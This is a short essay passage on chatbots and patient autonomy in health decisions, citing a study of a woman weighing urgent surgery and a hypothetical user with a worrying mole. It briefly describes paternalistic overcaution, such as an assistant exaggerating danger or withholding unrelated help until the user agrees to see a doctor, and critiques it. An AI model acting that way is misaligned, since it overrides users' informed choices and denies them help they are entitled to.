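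Patients can also use a chatbot to gain time to decide. In the study by Cao and colleagues, a woman with a uterine disease had been urged by her doctor to schedule surgery that day because there might be no bed later. She chose to think it over and discuss it with a chatbot and her family, and felt that the initiative was hers. Whether the delay was wise depends on medical details the study doesn't give. An assistant that respected her choice would still have to tell her plainly if waiting was dangerous.

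Persistence becomes paternalistic when an assistant ignores a reason it has already heard, exaggerates the danger, or withholds unrelated help until the user agrees to see a doctor. If the woman with the mole understands the risk, has made an appointment and asks the assistant to stop mentioning it, the assistant should stop and help her with the move. If she writes a week later that the mole has started to bleed, it should bring up the doctor again.
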